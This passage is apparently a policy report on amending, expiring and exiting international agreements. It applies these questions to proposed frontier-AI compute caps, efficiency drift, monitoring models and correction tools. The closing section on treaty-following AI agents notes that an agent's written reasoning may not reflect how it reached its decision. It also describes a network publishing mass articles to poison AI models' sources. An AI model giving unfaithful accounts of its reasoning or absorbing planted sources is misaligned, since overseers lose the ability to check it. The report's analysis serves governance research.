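The clause is also only one of Washington's sources of pressure, and probably not the strongest. In 2025 the Trump administration put tariffs on Canadian and Mexican steel, aluminium and cars, citing national security, and that October Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a television advertisement. Any party can also leave the agreement on six months' notice. The clause adds a yearly occasion to make demands, with little immediate harm to the government that makes them. Canada and Mexico are harmed sooner, because a company deciding where to build a car factory has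 to consider whether the agreement will still be in force after 2036.

### Satellites under interim rules

In 1964 the United States was far ahead in satellite technology, and other countries wanted to join a worldwide communications network without accepting permanent American control. They therefore used interim agreements to set up Intelsat, an international organisation that would own the satellites. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, managed the system and held 61% of the votes, which matched its share of the investment. New members could reduce that share, but never below 50.6%. This meant Comsat could block any decision, although it needed some support from others to pass important ones.

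The interim agreements required Intelsat's governing committee to report by the start of 1969 on what should replace them, with the aim of having permanent rules a year later. Negotiations took until 1971, and the new agreements entered into force in February 1973. They shifted control in three ways:

- Votes on the board followed each country's use of the system, and no member could cast more than 40%.
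- A director general answerable to the members took over from Comsat as manager, after a transition of several years.
- All member states gained a seat in an assembly where each had one vote.

Comsat's share of the votes later fell to about a quarter. This is surprising because the interim terms continued by default and Comsat did best under them. It probably accepted a smaller share because it needed its partners. An international satellite call requires a ground station at each end, and foreign telephone authorities owned the stations abroad. European governments were also starting to develop their own communications satellites. The schedule made the members negotiate, but the other members' growing importance to the network probably did more to reduce Comsat's share. The permanent rules still arrived three years late, and Comsat kept its majority in the meantime.

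### What a deadline costs

Scheduled decisions most help governments that would otherwise never get the subject onto the agenda. Coffee growers in Africa and telephone authorities in Europe both won better terms through such decisions. A promised review helps much less if nothing happens when the review fails, as with the whaling moratorium.

But an expiry date gives the most bargaining power to whichever party can best manage without the treaty, whether or not it has a good complaint about drift. The United States, for example, depends less on North American trade than Canada or Mexico does. An expiry date is also a crude way to correct a misreading, because the parties must put the whole treaty at risk to change one clause.

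Bargaining tends to run up to the deadline, as with New START in 2021, and sometimes past it. When START, an earlier nuclear treaty, expired in December 2009, its successor was not ready, and American inspectors could not visit Russian nuclear sites for over a year, as Koremenos notes in *(Re)discovering the continent*. Such a gap does little harm to a coffee agreement but can be dangerous when a treaty restrains rivals.

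Parties may also start preparing for a treaty's end while it is still in force. In 1934, Japan's navy began designing the Yamato, a battleship far above the treaty's 35,000-ton limit, and laid it down within a year of the treaty's end. Finke expects a similar problem if an agreement on AI has a fixed end date. Developers confident that governments would not renew it could spend its last years preparing to expand, and companies would know exactly when to lobby.

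## What do proposed agreements on frontier AI say about changing their own terms?

Finke's concern about expiry dates is still hypothetical, because as of December 2026 no treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to restrict it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it an "AI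 Dialogue". The difference matters little for a series of meetings, but in a treaty the definition of the term would decide which systems the limits cover.

The planned US-China AI incident channel has no start date, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

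Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" would start without a human. A drone that chose its own target might break the first promise but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

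No treaty had followed by early December, so either government can drop these commitments without notice, and the other would have no agreed text to hold it to.

### The European convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and sets no limit on capability. It enters into force once five signatories have ratified it, including three Council of Europe members. A year after it opened, it still had fewer than five ratifications.

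The Council of Europe's AI convention is hard to amend. Under Article 28, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council's member governments, must approve an amendment, and every party must then accept it. A party from outside Europe can therefore block an amendment but has no vote on the committee that must approve it. A government that dislikes how the convention develops can leave far more quickly than it can correct it, because Article 35 lets a party withdraw about three months after giving notice, without stating a reason.

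Villalobos and Maas add in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that the convention exempts national security, defence and work done before a system is deployed. Those exemptions cover much of what an agreement on frontier AI would have to regulate.

### A draft that two governments could rewrite

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed draft of a treaty on frontier AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft would cap training runs at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cap is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute.

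An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below it, a technical body under a Director-General would run the inspections. The terms could change in two ways:

- **Thresholds.** The Director-General may change the cap at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either member can refuse.
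- **Articles.** The Council can amend the treaty itself, and the amendment takes effect as soon as its members agree. Other parties may suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

Scher and colleagues chose this structure because an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties must consent. They are right about this, since two governments agree far more often than 46. They also expect the consensus rule to resist short-term pressure to relax the limits. It will, as long as either Washington or Beijing wants to keep them. If both decide that the limits are too burdensome, they can raise the cap for everybody, and the other parties cannot stop them.

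If the Council deadlocks, the compute cap stays at the old number but becomes less strict as training methods improve, so a government that wanted looser limits could get them by vetoing every cut. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap would after three years achieve what took 27 times as much computation when the treaty began, and the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² to remain as strict.

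The draft guards against this by banning the research that produces such gains and by letting the technical body test new models to see whether the thresholds still make sense. The ban is more important but harder to enforce, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might make progress unnoticed.

The draft is also unclear about whether routine changes need approval. Under Article III the Director-General "proposes" them, which suggests that they need approval before they take effect. Under Article XIV the technical body "may change" the details, subject to a veto, which suggests that changes take effect unless someone objects. The choice between these two procedures made a large difference in the shipping conventions.

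### Leaving without the chips

The same draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues think making superintelligent AI safe may take decades and that a pause of, say, five years might be too short. They list conditions that might justify lifting the limits, such as a research field with years of success in solving safety problems. But they leave the details open and do not include the conditions in the treaty text.

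A party may leave the proposed agreement on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used the same formula to leave the ABM Treaty. During those 12 months, the departing party must help the others ensure it cannot build dangerous AI afterwards. It must hand over or permanently disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

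Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. They fear that if one country withdrew to race ahead, others would follow, and they take North Korea as evidence that sanctions may not stop a determined state. The 12 months are meant to give the parties time to remove the hardware.

This makes sense if a state leaves to build dangerous AI, but a government that left because the two Council members had changed the treaty into something it never accepted would face the same consequences. Most parties would thus be unable to vote on amendments or to leave without heavy losses. A state that believes its supreme interests are at stake is also unlikely to destroy its best computers because a treaty it is leaving requires it, particularly if that state is the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches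 that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips, but left them out of the draft.

### Finke's comparison

Where Scher and colleagues leave the end of the limits open, Finke starts from that question. What should have to happen before the parties raise a compute cap? The paper assumes an agreement between the NATO countries and China, with weaker states outside it and little to enforce it except reputation. It rates seven kinds of condition on four criteria:

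- **Accuracy**: whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability**: whether everyone can tell that it has been met.
- **Sovereignty**: whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its own view of the risk changes.
- **Precedent**: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition | What would loosen or end the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
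|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the consent of all parties | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | A date, with a vote on extension | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | One state's decision to withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | A period without serious harm | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Global AI project | The creation of a joint international developer | Medium | High | Low | Low |
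| Progress in preparedness | Advances in safety research and in society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | Whatever a new body proposes and the parties accept | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

Some of these ratings look too high. Finke rates accuracy "medium" but concedes that an incident-free period under the limits is weak evidence that development would be safe without them, and that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. The paper also rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table.

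Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and recommends the option in the last row. That agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw on four months' notice.

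The comparison does not really support this choice, because the recommended option, later specification, has no rating on the most important criterion. A rough calculation counts high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and weights the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Progress in preparedness leads the rated options with 23 points out of 30, followed by the absence of incidents with 21. Later specification could score anything from 17 to 29, depending on what the new body came up with. The weights are invented, but the missing rating would leave this score uncertain under any others.

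Finke's better argument is that nobody can yet write a good test of preparedness, because experts disagree about which risks matter most, and that five years under the limits would show how safety research fares. This is a reason to wait before fixing the conditions, but it doesn't explain why the limits should lapse if the parties then fail to agree on them. Because the limits lapse by default, a government that wants them gone could reject every proposal, refuse the extension and let the term run out. Finke criticizes fixed time limits on much the same grounds, yet recommends one. Finke also suggests letting a subset of the parties approve the conditions, which would stop a single government from blocking them, but doesn't say which subset or explain the choice of five years and two years.

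Finke justifies the four months' notice with a hypothetical outside country that obtains enough chips to match the treaty's cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready.

Being able to leave on four months' notice protects a party against outsiders, but it also gives the remaining parties little warning if one of them leaves. A departing state may be a more dangerous rival than an outsider, since it probably already has large data centres. Scher and colleagues set a notice period of twelve months largely because they were worried about this. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider could catch up, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The example only partly fits, since Japan's notice eventually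 ended that treaty for everyone.

### Letting safety institutes move the threshold

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposals for international rules to start applying at compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Negotiators will probably need to correct whichever threshold they choose. One proposal in the review would have governments meet at least once a year to do this, and two other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months.

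Scholefield and colleagues propose that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan, set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. A model above the threshold would be allowed, but its developer would have to pass audits, and governments would pause the work if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

This "conditional" design avoids Finke's problem because the treaty doesn't have to set a date or event for lifting its limits. A safe model can go ahead at any time. But someone has to determine that a model is safe, and Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that current tests cannot certify this. They also don't explain how the institutes would resolve disagreements. China has no single official institute, and several bodies share the functions of one.

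Their list of provisions includes no duration, amendment procedure or exit clause. The Vienna Convention's general rules would fill the gaps, so amendments would bind only the states that accepted them, and lawyers would have to argue over whether any state could withdraw. The proposal with the most easily adjusted threshold would therefore give the least guidance on changing its other terms.

### Agreeing on the outline first

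Under a framework convention, states agree on broad aims and institutions, then add the detail in separate agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas favour this approach for AI because a single detailed treaty, perhaps written in a hurry, could lock in bad rules for decades.

The obvious danger is that the protocols will be delayed. By the paper's count, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement took effect 11 and 22 years after the UN climate convention did. The Montreal Protocol took effect within months of the ozone convention, but under the unusually favourable conditions described earlier. The paper also cites the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's reason to expect delay, which is that governments usually choose a framework because they cannot agree on the substance, so the protocols start from a stalemate.

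Villalobos and Maas therefore propose a hybrid convention. It would contain firm duties where states already agree, possibly including bans on certain very dangerous systems, and would list the protocols that governments must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. A conference of the parties could develop the inspection system without a new protocol. These are sensible improvements, though a duty to negotiate can't produce an agreement, as the London naval conference showed in 1936. They also help mainly with adding rules. Villalobos and Maas say little about how the parties would remove a firm duty that proved mistaken.

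### Limiting ability instead of computation

Negotiators want to limit what a model can do, and a compute cap is a proxy for that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict abilities directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before developers train it. Finke thinks such restrictions may be possible, for instance on systems that can copy themselves or carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. If the restrictions matched the real risks, the treaty would need no conditions for relaxing them. But nobody has yet defined levels of ability in a way that developers could not game.

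Perplexity, one possible yardstick, measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the pieces that actually came next. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave each a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity a model may have.

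Perplexity has an advantage over a compute cap because it measures the result of training rather than an input. If a better method got more out of the same computation, the score would reflect it, so the limit would not become looser as training methods improved, as the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft could. Developers can also forecast the score fairly well before a training run, which they cannot do for most abilities.

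A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would cover only part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, can make it much better at writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The limit would therefore give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

This could create a new kind of drift, in which companies stay within the agreed figure while building systems far beyond what it was meant to allow. Compute caps have a similar weakness, but Scher and colleagues' cap at least counts the computation spent on reinforcement learning.

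### Are binding limits unlikely, or unwise?

Many specialists doubt that governments will agree to any of this soon. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who point to great-power rivalry, the different regulatory approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and how slowly treaties are negotiated and ratified. Those researchers would rather strengthen existing institutions and use standards and voluntary codes. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

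Others think limits would be a mistake even if governments could agree on them. In *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), the Treasury secretary argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Trump is open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Scher and colleagues accept part of this case, acknowledging that the drawbacks of their plan include the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead, the risk that inspectors learn secrets, and new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the danger of extinction outweighs these drawbacks, so much of the disagreement is about how likely extinction is.

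The prediction that no treaty is coming soon has better support than the claim that one would be harmful, but it rests on present politics, which could change quickly. The incident channel and the understanding on military AI resemble the early steps in Scher and colleagues' staged plan, which begins with joint declarations and secure lines of communication. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public and governments may act only after AI has caused concrete harm. In that case, negotiators would probably write the first limits quickly and under pressure, with little evidence about where to set them.

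## How could a frontier AI agreement be made correctable without making it easy to weaken?

Governments that write their first limits in a hurry will probably have to correct them soon. In an invented example, ten states, including the two leading AI powers, agree to ban any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. They intend to stop anyone from building a system much more capable than 10²⁵ operations could produce on the day they signed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight published proposals, four of which name a figure, and their strict caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

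### The same number, a looser limit

A fixed cap loosens as training becomes more efficient, and Scher and colleagues' draft also has this weakness. Researchers measure this effect with effective compute, which is the computation used multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen date. If efficiency triples every year, it grows by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in five years. A run at the cap then achieves what would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations at signing, even though every party has complied and nobody has changed the text.

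Threefold a year is now a low estimate. It is close to a 2024 finding, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table repeats the calculation for these rates. Its last column assumes 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, running at half their rated speed.

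| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after five years | Cap that would restore the original limit | Time 16 H100s need to reach that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 32 | 3 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 3× | 243 | 4 × 10²² | 2 months |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 3.5 hours |
| 50× (high end) | 312 million | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 4 seconds |

The same 16 chips would need about 40 years to reach the original cap. If Ho's best guess is right, the parties could lower the cap as far as the arithmetic requires and still fail, because inspectors could not find every cluster able to exceed it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues more generally that limits on computation stop working once a single consumer graphics chip can train a dangerous model.

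The estimates are uncertain, and Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found gains of 16 to 60 times a year among recent models, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses an older figure of 2 to 6 times. A cap might also slow the gains. Ho describes experiments where some improvements helped large runs much more than small ones, so developers who cannot train larger models would miss part of the benefit. But he attributes much of the progress to better data, including distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Developers under a cap could still train small models on the outputs of any larger model that already existed.

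A cap that has drifted this far still slows growth in training computation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow by another factor of 3,125 over five years without a cap. A government content with the drifted limit could therefore claim, with some justification, that the agreement was working.

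### Less time to answer a violation

The agreement could weaken even if algorithms stopped improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a full pause between a leading country and one six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep installing chips during the pause, the same secret programme would need only 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two, even though the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

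Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter this:

1. Monitoring that produces *m* findings a month catches a secret programme within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−mw).
2. Compared with an open race, a country gains 2.2 from cheating undetected and 1.5 from mutual compliance. Cheating stops paying once *m* reaches ln(2.2/1.5) ÷ *w*, or 0.383 ÷ *w*.
3. Each country will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, because anything more would cost it more than the agreement is worth. The time to respond must therefore be at least 6.9 months.
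4. It falls below that after about 19 months, and the agreement then no longer pays for itself.

The 19 months are not a forecast, because the payoffs are invented. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan also assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, whereas Epoch AI finds that the capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine. Slower growth would lengthen the period. The direction of the result matters more than the date. A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within ten months would be adequate at first but useless a year later, so the parties need to be able to update inspection deadlines as well as the cap.

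### Six correction tools

Nobody has published the full set of rules below. The last column shows what comes from proposals and what is only inferred from older treaties.

| Tool | Rule in the ten-party example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Commission of the parties | Both leading states and five of the other eight can issue a binding interpretation. It covers only training runs that start later. | Inference from NAFTA and later investment treaties |
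| Technical annex | The same majority can move the cap, by up to a factor of ten a year, or change an inspection deadline. | Adjustable thresholds: Scher and colleagues. Majority and range: inference from the ozone and whaling treaties |
| Review panel | Seven members, each with a single six-year term, settle disputes about facts and about whether a change follows the rules. | Inference from the WTO and the UNCITRAL draft |
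| Scheduled review | The parties meet every six months. | Standards that change with time: Gan. Interval: inference from the efficiency estimates |
| Expiry date | Any loosening of the cap ends after a year unless the parties renew it. | Inference, extending the 30-day limit on emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft |
| Exit | A party gives 12 months' notice and accepts inspections for two years after it leaves. | Notice: Scher and colleagues. Later inspections: inference from survival clauses |

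**The commission** could decide what the treaty's words cover. For example, if a company trained three models just below the cap and merged them into one, the commission could count this as a single run. It could not decide that 10²⁵ means 10²⁴, because an interpretation may not contradict the ordinary meaning of the text. The state whose company benefits from a gap will probably refuse to close it, so any question the commission has not answered within 60 days should go to the panel, much as Canada and China agreed for some investment disputes. Applying interpretations only to later runs avoids the main complaint about the NAFTA note, but it gives companies a reason to start large runs just before a meeting. A time limit on runs already under way would reduce that problem. An American president would also be wise to ask the Senate to accept the commission's powers when it approves the treaty,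 since the conditions the Senate attached in 1988 could otherwise require it to vote on each new interpretation.

**The annex** deals with the number itself, which ordinary amendments would change too slowly. Protocol 15 to the European human rights convention took eight years to enter into force, and a fixed cap that loosened tenfold a year would by then be 100 million times looser. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes, the European Commission can quickly change the computation threshold in the EU's AI Act by delegated act, without a full vote of the European Parliament. Rival powers have no shared executive they would trust to do this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects them to renegotiate such thresholds continuously, in either direction.

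Progress in AI can be used to argue for either raising or lowering a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. The EU's threshold triggers extra duties for developers, and it covers more models as ordinary training runs grow. A ban meant to hold ability constant would instead have to lower its threshold as AI progresses. The annex should therefore state what the cap is for. Otherwise, those who want to raise it and those who want to lower it will cite the same evidence.

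Companies would have more influence over this evidence than they had over the ozone panels. Some chemical companies expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs, but AI developers have no substitute to sell, and they alone know how efficient their newest methods are. A company that had found a tenfold improvement would have good reason to hide it from rivals and regulators. As a partial answer, the parties' own scientists could train a reference model every year with the same amount of computation and compare it with the previous one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* supports using such evaluations to calibrate a threshold, though the yearly reference run is this report's inference. The run would miss secret methods unless companies had to disclose them, and if they did, each leading state would fear that inspectors were passing its companies' methods to the other.

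**The panel** would rule on whether a run exceeded the cap, but it could not set the cap or create new duties. To avoid the vacancies that disabled the WTO's Appellate Body, members would stay until their successors arrived, and the remaining members would fill any seat the parties left empty for 60 days. Seven of the ten parties, including both leading states, could overrule the panel through the commission. Secrecy would be harder to deal with, because the best evidence of a hidden training run would often come from intelligence agencies, which would not want to show a judge from a rival state how they got it. The panel could hear such evidence in private and publish only its conclusions, as long as the accused state could respond to the substance of the evidence. The panel would still depend on a leading state's willingness to accept a ruling against itself.

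Frequent **reviews** keep errors small. If effective compute at the cap grows tenfold a year, it roughly triples in six months. But reviews may change little if the existing terms continue by default, as the five-yearly conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty show.

**An expiry date** for the whole agreement could reduce cheating, an advantage Finke does not discuss. In Gan's model, a follower that needs eight months to catch up has little to gain from cheating if the limits end in six. But Finke's worry that developers would spend the last years preparing to expand may be equally sound, so a fixed end could also increase stockpiling. If the expiry date applied to each loosening instead, a weaker cap would lapse unless renewed, though this would not undo a model that someone trained while it was in force.

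**Exit** is less dangerous when other states can see what the departing state is doing. A departing state stays under the cap during its notice period, so the others learn of its plans before it starts a training run above it. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so inspections lasting that long would let the others watch most of the first expansion. The departing state would have a reason to admit inspectors if it kept receiving the inspection reports on everyone else. Continued inspections are a lighter demand than Scher and colleagues' rule that a departing state must give up its chips, so they may be easier to accept but would also protect the others less. Drafters could also copy a safeguard Finke mentions from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, under which a state that is fighting a war when its withdrawal would take effect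 remains bound until the war ends. No clause can keep inspectors in a country that is determined to expel them, as North Korea showed.

### Who gains from deadlock?

Each leading state has a veto in this example, and it is hard to imagine either signing without one. The effect of a veto depends on what happens to the cap by default when the states disagree. Suppose they reach a review two years after signing and then disagree until the end of year five. The cap could stay where it is, tighten threefold each year, or lapse, letting training runs resume growing fivefold each year.

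| Default outcome | Effective limit after five years, if efficiency gains are 3× a year | If they are 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| The cap stays | 243 times the original | 100,000 times |
| The cap tightens threefold a year from year two | 9 times | 3,700 times |
| The cap lapses in year two | 30,000 times (no limit applies) | 12.5 million times (no limit applies) |

Suppose that one leading state wants the effective limit to stay at its original level, while the other wants it to rise a thousandfold.

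If the cap stays unchanged and efficiency triples each year, deadlock benefits the ambitious state, which ends up within about a factor of four of its aim without conceding anything. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year, the cap ends up allowing a hundred times more than even that state wanted. The ambitious state then has its own reason to agree to a lower cap, so faster drift may make a correction easier to negotiate.

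If the cap tightens threefold a year, deadlock serves the cautious state only if efficiency improves at roughly the same rate. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the result of 3,700 is much closer to what the ambitious state wanted. A tenfold schedule would be safer in that case, but if efficiency only tripled, the limit would drift in the other direction, falling in effect to a quarter of its original level.

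If the cap lapses, both states go further than either wants, which should encourage a deal. But the lapse harms them unequally, because the state with more data centres running can expand at once while the other is still building. The state with more data centres can therefore demand concessions for renewing the cap. The figures for a lapse probably understate the change, since developers could go straight to a much larger training run.

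If the parties want to preserve the original limit, a modest tightening schedule looks best. The ambitious state would need the cautious state's consent to stop the schedule, so the two-state veto would protect the cap. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no treaty has tested it on AI. But if research made powerful AI safe, the cautious state could use its veto to keep the ban in place, much as opponents of whaling have kept the moratorium. Also, after less than six years of threefold cuts, the cap would reach a level that 16 unmonitored chips could exceed within a month. The schedule should probably stop there, and the parties would need another kind of limit by then.

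Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the two leading states could loosen the cap on their own. Requiring consent from five of the other eight parties would prevent that. The leading states have little reason to offer this protection unless some of the other parties control something the leading states need, such as the machines that make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues allow for adding states with such leverage to their council.

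### How easy should change be?

The best argument for making the agreement easy to change is that negotiators do not know where to set its limits. Proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand and estimates of yearly progress by a factor of 25, so whatever they choose will probably be wrong. States may also accept stricter terms at the start if they know they can fix a mistake later. A rigid text does not prevent change, because governments may leave a rule in place and stop following it, as happened with the drug conventions.

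Those who favour making the agreement hard to change worry that the parties would misuse an easy procedure. The leading state gives up an advantage by accepting a cap, so it will accept one only if it expects the cap to last. If seven governments can raise the cap at the next meeting, companies know whom to lobby, and each leading state has to prepare in case the lobbying succeeds. Those preparations would look like cheating to the other side. Easy change also invites threats, because a government that can get new terms in six months has a reason to make trouble repeatedly.

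Requiring two successful votes, a year apart, to loosen the cap would reduce the risk of loosening it by mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that political pressure produces a mistaken vote to loosen. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such vote is 65%. If loosening requires two votes and each year's pressure is independent, the chance of a mistaken loosening falls to 8%. Real pressure often lasts more than a year, so the actual benefit would be smaller. A justified loosening would also take a year longer.

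This suggests making the cap easy to tighten and hard to loosen, but that conclusion depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Someone who thinks a dangerous model could cause irreversible harm will see a cap that is too loose for a year as much worse than one that is too tight. Someone who thinks the danger is small will worry more that a tight cap would delay medicines and reduce growth, and will want the same rule for tightening and loosening. States that hold the second view may refuse to join a treaty that makes loosening harder. They might join if the same vote could move the cap in either direction within a narrow range, and only loosening beyond that range required a second vote.

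### AI agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a different way to make commitments credible. Governments would build their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to follow instructions except where an action would breach a designated treaty. In the ten-party example, an agent that assigns work to a government data centre would decline to start a run above the cap, even if a minister ordered it. Other states would need to know that the government was using only agents of the approved kind, but they would not have to read every instruction it gave them.

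The paper describes several unsolved problems. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its conclusion, which makes its legal reasoning difficult to check. A state might also run other agents in a hidden data centre. Where a term has several defensible readings, each government may prefer agents that choose the reading that suits it, as its lawyers do now.

Reinterpretation raises a further problem. If the commission decides that merged models count as one run, somebody has to make sure that every agent applies the new reading. The paper mentions two methods:

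- **Frequent retraining.** This leaves the update to whoever controls the model, normally the government that uses it or the company that supplies it. Either could delay the change or slant it.
- **A database of the parties' later agreements, which agents consult as they work.** Power then moves to whoever maintains the database.

An open collection of sources would be easy to corrupt. The paper cites studies of a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. It also cites tests in which leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. It proposes allowing agents to rely only on authenticated records.

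Updating a database fits better with inspection than retraining does. Inspectors can check that a model is identical to the approved version, but they would have to approve it again after every retraining. With a database, only the official record changes, so the commission should control that record. Each new entry should carry the signatures of both leading states and a date on which all agents switch to it. Before that date, the review panel could test the agents on hypothetical cases, a task the paper suggests for a special tribunal. If a leading state withheld its signature, the agents would keep applying the old reading, so the panel's rulings would need to enter the record without requiring signatures. These arrangements are inferred from the earlier cases and do not appear in the paper.

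The paper also considers letting the agents' own conduct guide interpretation. A treaty could provide that later practice under Article 31(3) includes the practice of other treaty-following agents, each of which might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. The paper argues that this would protect against manipulation, because such a large record would be hard to falsify. But the agents could also settle on a reading that no government had chosen, and do so between two meetings of the commission. It would be safer to give their decisions no weight in interpreting the treaty until the parties had endorsed them.
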